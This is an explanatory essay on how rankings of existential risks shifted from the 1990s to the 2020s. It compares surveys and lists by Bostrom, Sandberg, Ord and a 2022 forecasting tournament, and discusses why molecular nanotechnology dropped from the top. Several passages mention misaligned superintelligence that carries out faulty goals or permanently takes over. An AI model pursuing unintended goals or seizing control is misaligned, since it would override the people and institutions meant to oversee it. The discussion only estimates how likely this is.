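# How rankings of existential risks changed from the 1990s to the 2020s

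## What a ranking of existential risks measures and how it can change

Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence are the usual examples. Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to compare these dangers, sometimes by ranking them and sometimes by giving each a probability. They do this partly to help decide how to divide scarce research time and money.

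Around 2000, molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build objects by positioning molecules with atomic precision) was at or near the top of existential risk rankings, and AI was one entry among several. By the 2020s, AI led most lists, engineered pandemics (those started by deliberately modified pathogens) ranked high, and nanotechnology had almost disappeared. Climate change stayed low as a cause of extinction. The dangers themselves may have changed, people may have learned more about them, or different people may have begun drawing up the lists. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

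### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, from one person to all of humanity. Intensity is how badly the event affects each member of that group. Harm is "endurable" if the victims can recover from it and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. Existential risks are global and terminal, whereas a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal.

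Extinction risk is the narrower risk that no humans, or almost none, survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Some of the worst futures that people in this field discuss are existential catastrophes in which humanity survives. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. In another example, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. An observer just after such a takeover could not know that it was permanent. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice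 and humanity’s potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord deals with delayed effects by dating the catastrophe to the point of no return. He explains that warming could therefore count as an existential catastrophe this century even if the collapse it made unavoidable came later.

"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. The forecasting studies that matter most for the recent rankings use a threshold close to the higher one. The economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that their questions were about the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

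### Why world war ranks high for deaths and low for extinction

World War II killed about 66 million people, some 3% of everyone then alive, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. On Bostrom's grid, even a war like that is endurable if fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on how likely various disasters were before 2100. For all wars taken together, the median answer was 98% for at least a million deaths, 30% for at least a billion and 4% for human extinction. War ranked first of the eight listed dangers at both death thresholds but third for extinction, behind nanotechnological weapons and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every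 intellectual task. The estimate for natural pandemics fell from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction, while the estimate for superintelligence only halved, from 10% to 5%. Participants apparently thought that an AI that killed a million people would have roughly an even chance of killing everyone.

War drops in the ranking mostly because a war that killed everyone would have to be more than 100 times larger than World War II, as 80,000 Hours notes, and nearly every leader involved would want to stop it long before then. Most wars stay small while a few grow enormous, so researchers can fit a curve to past wars and estimate the chance of one larger than any yet seen. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller did this and got at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of extinction per war, or about 1.5% over a century with 50 wars. 80,000 Hours considers that too high because the calculation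 extends the curve so far beyond the data. It puts the chance of a war between great powers by 2050 at about one in three, but the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at only 0.05% to 2%.

### What goes into a ranking

A ranking needs a list of dangers, an outcome, a period, one or more estimators, and a result, which can be an order or a set of probabilities. In 2002, Bostrom ranked eleven sudden extinction scenarios, including a catch-all for unforeseen ones, in rough order of likelihood. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. Ord's 2020 list was also one person's work, but it gave probabilities of existential catastrophe within 100 years.

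Lists from different years rarely cover both the same outcome and the same period. For example, the chance of extinction by 2100 is a different quantity from the chance of existential catastrophe within a century, so small differences between such figures mean little.

Who makes the estimates can matter as much as which outcome they estimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). According to the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of global catastrophe by 2100, about twice the median superforecaster's 9%, and a 6% chance of extinction, six times the median superforecaster's 1%.

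Most of these figures are degrees of belief, because there is no record of past human extinctions to count, as astronomers count craters and asteroids. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard and found that even a formal method relied heavily on judgement. Two teams had used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Ord asks readers to take his 2020 figures only as orders of magnitude.

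An estimate may also depend on an assumption about how people will behave. Ord put the total risk for the coming century at one in six, expecting people to recognise the dangers and respond. Ord's estimate would have been one in three if people were expected to carry on much as before. When Beard and colleagues interpret other people's estimates, they instead assume that efforts to reduce the risk stay at roughly their current level.

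### Probability and share

A danger can lose its place on a list without becoming any less likely. The useful quantity here is its share of total risk. If $p_i$ is the probability of catastrophe from source $i$, its share is roughly

$$\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

that is, its own probability divided by the sum of the probabilities of all the sources on the list.

In an invented list of two risks, A and B are each put at 2%, so each makes up half of the total. If estimators raise A to 10% and leave B alone, B's share falls to 2/12, or about 17%, even though nobody has changed their mind about B. Someone who looked only at the shares might wrongly conclude that B had become much safer or that people had stopped believing in it. New entries have a similar effect. If a danger C is added to the original pair at 2%, A and B each fall from half of the total to a third.

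The formula is an approximation for small, separate risks. If A and B are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is $1-(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. If both risks are 2%, this gives 3.96%, while simple addition gives 4%. If they are 10% and 2%, the figures are 11.8% and 12%. These errors are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Overlap is a more serious problem. The Oxford poll had one line for all wars and another for nuclear wars, so anyone who added up the column would count nuclear war twice. Real catastrophes also rarely have a single source. Beard and colleagues describe them as a combination of a triggering event, a breakdown that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to contain it. Whether to count a pandemic that starts during a war under "pandemic" or "war" is partly a choice about classification.

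### Three drivers of change

When a technology advances or stalls, the danger itself changes. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how people with less skill and more basic laboratories can soon repeat the latest breakthroughs in biotechnology. Very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but the chance that one of the people able to do it wants to grows with their number.

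However, an estimate for a whole century already includes some expected technological progress. Bostrom's 2002 ranking of superintelligence, for example, took into account more capable computers than those of 2002. A careful forecaster's estimate should stay about the same if technology advances as expected. It should change if a technology arrives sooner or later than the forecaster expected, or behaves differently.

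New evidence can change a ranking even when the danger itself has stayed the same. In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord put the chance of a hit by an asteroid 10 kilometres across at about one in 1.5 million in an average century. The chance for the next hundred years is perhaps a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the paths of what they believe to be all the near-Earth asteroids of that size. Bostrom gives a more extreme example. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, since people can only act on the best estimate they have.

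In a 2024 talk, Ord used climate change to distinguish lowering a risk from discovering that it was always lower. People responded to the threat of warming, and emissions came in below the worst of the paths that climate scientists had sketched. In the same period, scientists narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), and the extreme values looked less likely. Ord called that change "not causal, but evidential". Both developments lowered the estimated risk, but only the action on emissions made the world safer than it would have been.

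Like technology trends, action therefore changes the danger itself and not just the estimate of it. Political changes do too. Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen by 2024, after Russia invaded Ukraine and with the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States due to lapse. The categories also overlap in practice. A new AI system both advances the technology and provides evidence of how fast it is advancing.

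A ranking can change because of community focus, which means changes in the people, institutions, funders and questions behind it. This can happen even if the danger stays the same and nobody learns anything new about it. Bostrom first presented his 2002 paper, which put nanotechnology at the top, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which was founded to promote nanotechnology. The ranking could still be right, but the venue suggests which dangers the audience had already thought about.

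A survey from Harvard gives some idea of how large such effects could be. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) polled people who came to hear Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was around 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to almost the same question in 2023. After a 13-minute talk, a moderated discussion with counterarguments and audience questions, the median was around 70%. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

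The Harvard audience is only loosely comparable with the researchers, because its members had chosen to attend, the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. The audience's answers also changed within an hour, during which AI did not become more dangerous. That change is harder to dismiss, although some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

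### Telling the drivers apart

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If an estimate moves soon after a dated event, such as a new measurement, an outbreak or the release of an AI system, technology or evidence is the likelier cause. A slow drift with no such event, while new institutes and funders arrive, looks more like a change in community focus. But events also attract attention. Ord's 2024 talk described how AI risk went from an academic worry to a subject for governments in about 16 months, around the release of ChatGPT. Yet Ord found no clear rise or fall in the risk from AI itself since the book.

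Estimates from people outside the community that first raised the alarm are also useful, because if only its own members become more worried, they may simply be persuading one another or recruiting people who already agree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. When outsiders such as these superforecasters later change their estimates, something other than the standard arguments has probably persuaded them. Such a change doesn't show which group had the better estimate to begin with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that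 had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, though both had underestimated progress in AI.

A danger can fall from first place to fifth because it became less likely or because four others became more likely. Probabilities from both dates show which happened. If a ranking gives only an order, as Bostrom's 2002 list does, the explanation has to come from what people wrote about the danger at the time.

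## The main lists and surveys from 1996 to 2026

Most of the evidence for how the ranking changed comes from eight lists and surveys. The first three include no probabilities for individual dangers, so at best they show an order. Those from 2008 onwards include probabilities for most of the dangers they cover.

### Lists without separate probabilities, 1996 to 2003

The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) covered many possible causes of human extinction. Leslie separated the dangers people already recognised, such as nuclear war, disease, pollution and the greenhouse effect, from those they often overlooked, such as asteroids, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers and physics experiments. Leslie did not rank the dangers, but put the overall chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30%, or about 7% per century if the risk is spread evenly.

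Leslie based his total on the doomsday argument as well as the risks he listed. A person picked at random from everyone who will ever live would probably not be among the very first. If we can treat people alive today as randomly picked in this way, a long future with a vast population becomes less likely than it would otherwise seem. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but did not apply to humanity's actual situation.

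Bostrom's 2002 paper divided existential risks into four categories. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what would have been desirable, and in a "whimper" such a civilisation slowly loses what people value. The ranking that put nanotechnology first covered only the bangs, from most to least likely:

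1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is unknowingly living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered pathogen
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or "gray goo", in which self-replicating machines consume the biosphere
7. something unforeseen
8. a physics disaster, for example in a particle accelerator
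9. naturally occurring disease
10. an asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

Bostrom set no deadline for any of these, and left out supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts as too unlikely to cause extinction.

Fourth place probably understates how much AI worried Bostrom in 2002, because flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. It may have been listed twice because the bangs had to end all "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a machine that outlived humanity could arguably count as such life. In another shriek, a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world. Bostrom gave the shrieks as a group "substantial probability" but never ranked them against the bangs. Nanotechnology also had two entries, so we can't tell which technology Bostrom considered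 more dangerous overall. Bostrom gave a number only for the total risk of existential disaster, saying it would be misguided to put it below 25%.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. His estimate includes a collapse of civilisation that many people survive, so it is not a 50% chance of extinction. Rees discussed engineered diseases, nanotechnology, runaway machines and accelerator experiments but did not rank them, though he was particularly concerned about biological terror and error.

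### The first numbers for each danger, 2008 and 2015

In the Oxford survey of 2008, the median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 5% for nanotechnological weapons, 5% for superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars, 0.5% for the worst nanotechnology accident, 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. The median for all causes together was 19%.

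Six years after Bostrom's list, nanotechnology was still at the top, tied with AI, or slightly ahead if its two entries are added together. Nuclear war had dropped well below both.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a line blank to mean zero. If so, the published medians are too high, especially for dangers that many respondents thought absurd. They also mentioned the availability heuristic (judging things likelier when examples come easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a danger more total probability when it is split into parts). The survey listed nanotechnology as two items and AI as one, so unpacking bias could have raised nanotechnology's total relative to AI's. They did not report the number of respondents.

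The survey did not ask about climate change. When invited to name other risks, several participants wrote in climate-induced disasters, and others suggested totalitarian world government, resource shortages, and asteroids, but these additions were not given probabilities. Climate change is therefore missing from the 2008 ranking because of the organisers' choice of questions, and participants might have ranked it anywhere.

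Seven years later, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) gave climate change its own entry and its own probability estimate. Its main authors were Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They collected existing estimates and gave most of the risks two probabilities. One was for an "infinite impact", meaning roughly the end of human life or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The other was for reaching the "infinite threshold", an earlier stage at which societies and ecosystems become so unstable that an infinite impact could follow. For a pandemic, the threshold was about two billion deaths or more.

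Climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and unknown dangers were each given a 5% chance of reaching the threshold. The estimate was 1% for synthetic biology, 0.8% for nanotechnology, 0.5% for ecological catastrophe, 0.01% for asteroids and 0.002% for supervolcanoes. For AI it was a range of 0 to 10%. The estimates covered 100 years, except for climate change, where they covered 200 because of the long delay between emissions and their effects.

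The order for an infinite impact was very different. The estimate for AI stayed at 0 to 10%, but all the others fell: unknown dangers to 0.1%; climate change, synthetic biology and nanotechnology to 0.01% each; nuclear war to 0.005%; asteroids to 0.00013%; natural pandemics to 0.0001%; and supervolcanoes to 0.00003%. Pamlin and Armstrong found no usable estimate of an infinite impact from ecological catastrophe, and none at either level for the collapse of the global economic and political system or for bad global governance.

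AI's lead in this list depends on Pamlin and Armstrong's assumption that an AI able to cause the lesser disaster would probably be able to cause the greater one. They therefore used the same range for both of AI's estimates. For every other danger with two estimates, the second was at least 50 times smaller than the first, since most disasters that kill billions leave survivors who can rebuild. The assumption is reasonable for superintelligence, but they also described AI as the danger about which least was known, and wrote that the only probability estimates came from a small group that included many people with a passion for AI.

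Almost all the 2015 figures were lower than those the Oxford participants gave in 2008. The figure for nanotechnology was 0.01%, 500 times smaller than the 5% they gave to nanotechnological weapons, and the figures for engineered pathogens and nuclear war were each 200 times smaller. Only the figure for AI stayed near its 2008 level. A difference in method explains the drops better than a real fall in the risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons over those seven years would.

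### Ord's list and the 2022 tournament

Ord's 2020 list comes from the book *The Precipice*. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, came first at 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused dangers were next, at 1 in 30 each. Other human-caused dangers, a category that would include nanotechnology, came to 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each got 1 in 1,000. Natural pandemics got 1 in 10,000, as did asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars combined. The total risk was 1 in 6.

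Ord's list had far larger gaps between risks than the 2008 Oxford survey. The survey's respondents rated AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while Ord rated it 100 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Part of the difference is that existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, and includes a permanent AI takeover that some humans survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament (abbreviated "XPT") could show how far people disagree, which one person's list cannot. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, but the institute's accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gave 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, also from the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts,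 as does Williams, who wrote up the biological questions. The second version must be right, because Hadshar's table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

The participants had 59 questions to debate and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later worked with members of the other group. Each team wrote up its main arguments.

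Accuracy about 2100 was hard to reward in 2022, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted these answers best scored highest. The institute also offered prizes for good written explanations. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, which may have little to do with knowing the future. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

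The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from other natural causes. The figure for engineered pathogens alone was 0.01%. Experts gave much higher figures in their own fields, at 3% for AI, 0.55% for nuclear weapons and 1.01% for pathogens, with engineered pathogens making up almost all of the last figure.

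The superforecasters considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but they ranked nuclear weapons first as a cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. They estimated the chance of such a catastrophe at 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI, 1% from natural pathogens, 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 0.05% from other natural causes. The AI experts gave AI 12%, and the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8%.

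Williams states that every group in the tournament thought biological dangers were the least likely of the three human-related threats to cause extinction. The superforecasters' forecasts support this, but the figures that experts gave in their own fields do not, because the biological experts' 1.01% is almost twice the nuclear experts' 0.55%. However, the expert figures for extinction come from different people answering different questions, and the groups were very small, with 29 experts on AI, 13 on nuclear risks and seven on biological risks.

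The biological estimates also had a weaker basis than the rest. Funders worried that debating the deadliest possible pathogens might produce dangerous ideas, so the institute put those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without team discussion or written explanations. Fourteen biological experts answered the first survey, and only half of them answered the second. Williams warns that the institute recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they do not represent biosecurity specialists in general. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of all the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

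The institute did not ask forecasters to estimate the risk from nanotechnology. In the teams' written arguments, however, some forecasters listed self-replicating nanobots, along with engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, among the ways an AI might kill everyone. The tournament also had no question about extinction from climate change, although it included questions on global temperature and clean technology. Its question about natural causes would not have covered warming caused by humans.

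Other results depended heavily on how the institute asked the question. After the tournament, it asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI that could cheaply replace human labour across the board, or transform the world as profoundly) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Much of the superforecasters' low estimate therefore reflected doubt that such systems would arrive by 2070. But even when both groups assumed they would, the experts' estimate was six times as high.

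The institute also ran a parallel survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but nobody had tested this. The second decimal place in a figure like 0.38% therefore means very little.

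The participants agreed more on spending than on probabilities. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of them, superforecasters at the end of the tournament gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but AI was underfunded at the time.

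Forecasting accuracy so far does little to settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no link between accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold clearly different views from the least accurate quarter. Karger and colleagues did find that people strongly worried about AI had overestimated how worried the other participants were.

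### The lists side by side

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey about AI. It is the most recent source, but it covers only AI, so it can't be used to rank AI against other dangers. In the table below, AI's share of total risk is based on each source's own estimate for all causes. The 2015 source has no overall estimate, so the sum of its entries is used instead.

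| List and estimator | Outcome and period | Leading entries | Nanotechnology | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie (1996), one author | Extinction within five centuries | No ranking; 30% overall | Listed | Unknown |
| Bostrom (2002), one author | Sudden extinction, no deadline | Nanotechnology, nuclear war, simulation shutdown, superintelligence | First and sixth | Unknown |
| Rees (2003), one author | Collapse of present civilisation by 2100 | No ranking; at least 50% overall | Discussed | Unknown |
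| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | Nanotechnological weapons 5%, AI 5%, wars 4% | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents | 5/19, or 26% |
| Global Challenges (2015), existing estimates | End of human life or permanent collapse within 100 years (climate 200) | AI 0–10%, unknown dangers 0.1% | 0.01% | Between 0 and 99% |
| Ord (2020), one author | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3.3%, unforeseen 3.3% | Within a 2% catch-all | 10/16.7, or 60% |
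| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | AI 0.38%, nuclear 0.074% | No question | 0.38/1, or 38% |
| 2022 tournament, experts in each field | Extinction by 2100 | AI 3%, pathogens 1.01%, nuclear 0.55% | No question | 3/6, or 50% |
| LEAP (2026), panel on AI | AI questions, some conditional on how AI develops | No ranking | No entry | Unknown |

The shares from 2008 and 2022 are rough because medians do not add up the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters each see a 6% chance of extinction, but the first expects it only from AI, the second only from war and the third only from disease. The median for each danger is zero, because two of the three gave it no chance, yet the median for the total is 6%. Averages do add up, with 2% for each danger and 6% in total, but one extreme answer can change an average a lot.

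The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. AI's share is therefore 38% if the divisor is the 1%, but 81% if it is the sum. Disagreement about which danger matters most could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because people in the tournament who were worried about one danger tended to be worried about the others too. If ordering them from least to most worried gave exactly the same order for every danger, the medians would add up. Dangers without a question of their own, including nanotechnology and climate change, may explain part of the gap, as may a fondness for round numbers like 1%.

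The eight medians in the Oxford survey add up to about 17.6%, close to the 19% estimate for all causes, but this sum counts nuclear war twice. Removing the duplicate raises AI's share only to 30%. Ord's list gives one person's estimates, not medians, but its rounded entries add up to about 19%, more than the 16.7% he gives as the total. Dividing by the sum of the entries would make AI's share 53% instead of 60%. Whether AI's share is calculated from the stated total or the sum of the entries, it was about a quarter to a third in the 2008 survey and more than half in Ord's 2020 list.

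In 2008, the Oxford participants gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which tied it for first place. In 2022, the AI experts gave it 3% and the superforecasters less than 0.5%, but both groups still ranked it first because their estimates for the other dangers were even lower. Different people took part in 2008 and 2022, so the lower numbers don't show that anyone had become less worried about AI.

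Ord and the superforecasters both put nuclear risk at roughly ten times natural risk or somewhat more, but Ord considered AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters only about five times. Hadshar writes that they agreed on the ratios between the dangers and disagreed only about their size, but their numbers match only for the first of these two ratios. They also ranked nuclear war and engineered disease in opposite orders. Ord thought engineered pandemics more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. By the early 2020s, people agreed much more that AI ranked first than about how to rank the other risks.

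### Lists by the same author

Comparing two lists by the same person should rule out differences between estimators as a cause of any change. Only three such comparisons are available, and two of them are weak.

In 2002, Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth among eleven dangers. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* called the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced. The change in emphasis is clear, but the book does not rank the eleven dangers again. A person can also write a book about a danger because it is neglected or especially interesting, so we can't infer a new probability from the book's focus.

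In 2014 Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2008 Oxford survey with Bostrom, published an article on the five biggest threats to human existence. He numbered them as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, superintelligence, nanotechnology and unknown dangers, without giving probabilities. Climate change was not among the five. The order doesn't establish a change since the 2008 survey, which put nanotechnology joint first and nuclear war fifth, because those figures came from the conference participants and Sandberg's own estimates that year may have been quite different. At most, the article shows that someone who knew the survey well still counted nanotechnology among the main dangers in 2014.

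Ord's comparison is the best of the three. In the February 2024 talk, he reviewed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI against the 2020 estimates. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in many ways but in no clear direction overall. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the risks had changed by that much.

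The COVID-19 pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT all happened between Ord's two assessments. Ord already ranked AI far above the other risks before ChatGPT, and its lead had not clearly grown or shrunk by the second assessment. The two clear changes were much too small to alter the ranking. If Ord had tripled the estimate for nuclear war, from 1 to 3 in 1,000, AI's share of the total risk would have fallen from 60% to about 59%.

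## Nanotechnology and why it fell from the top of the lists

Nobody has built the nanomachines that Bostrom ranked first among existential risks in 2002. People feared them because of a design and an argument about what would happen if it worked. Critics have attacked the design for more than 20 years without refuting it, and much of the argument still stands. The biggest change has been in how soon people expect the machines, if at all.

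### Drexler's design

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories building successively smaller factories, until the smallest machines could make products with atomic precision. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in position to bond, instead of leaving them to collide by chance in a liquid, as in ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells, already do something similar when they join amino acids one by one.

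Drexler's more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, concentrated on a "nanofactory", a programmable machine perhaps small enough to fit on a desk. Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which would make small parts, and larger devices would join the parts into a finished object. The raw materials would be common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

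Drexler calculated that such systems could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and could double their own productive capacity in the same time. These figures appear in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The speed comes from the small scale. A moving part one-millionth the size can repeat its motion about a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery produces about a million times as much.

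The word "nanotechnology" now covers almost any work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, including carbon nanotubes and the microscopes that image single atoms. The existential risk lists were about the kind Drexler described, and the shared name later caused a good deal of confusion. Open Philanthropy knew of no argument that the other kinds could cause a global catastrophe.

### Why Bostrom ranked misuse above accident

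A factory that copies itself from cheap materials could also make cheap weapons. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new types of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Designers could build and test a weapon on the spot, then produce it in large numbers with little industrial base.

Bostrom also warned that a malicious person might release bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. They could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. Designing such a robot seemed much easier than building a worldwide defence against it, so the weapon would probably exist for some time before the defence did. Governments would struggle to control the technology during that period because, unlike nuclear weapons, it would not require rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories.

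Defences that could stop a terrorist might still fail to prevent a war between states. Bostrom cited an argument that molecular manufacturing would be less stable than nuclear weapons because each side would have a strong incentive to keep building up its arsenal and, in a crisis, to strike first.

A small lead in nanotechnology could matter a great deal, because factories that double in number every 10,000 seconds double 8.6 times a day. A country that started one day before its rival would have about 400 times as many factories for as long as both kept growing at that rate. Chris Phoenix, who directed research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that a country with a sufficient lead might gain a decisive military advantage, and that one country might use force to stop another from acquiring the technology.

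Bostrom worried less about accidents than about deliberate misuse, because engineers can prevent accidents in many ways that wouldn't stop someone who wants the machines to escape. They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, confine them to sealed spaces, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working.

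But Bostrom thought the line between accident and misuse would sometimes be unclear. A civilian nuclear reactor cannot destroy the planet, but nuclear technology also led to missiles on hair-trigger alert, which someone could launch by mistake. Armies might take similar risks with nanotechnology. A state might even deliberately make its weapons hard to control so that its enemies would take its threats more seriously.

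In this part of the argument, Bostrom assumed that the technology would eventually mature. The ranking depends heavily on that assumption, because someone could accept every step about attack, defence and arms races and still give nanotechnology a low probability if they doubted that anyone would build it.

### What Bill Joy added

Fears about self-reproducing machines predate Drexler's 1986 book. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) names the physicist Freeman Dyson, who discussed such machines in a 1972 lecture, as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to raise the concern. Drexler gave gray goo only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but popular outlets such as *Omni* magazine soon spread the idea.

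Bill Joy brought concern about nanotechnology to a much larger audience in April 2000. He was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an opponent of technology. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, but one robot can become many. He also argued that individuals or small groups could use these technologies without rare materials or large facilities, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

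Joy argued that an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because a nanotechnological weapon could target one region or people with particular genes. He also warned that the defence Drexler had proposed, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", by which he meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

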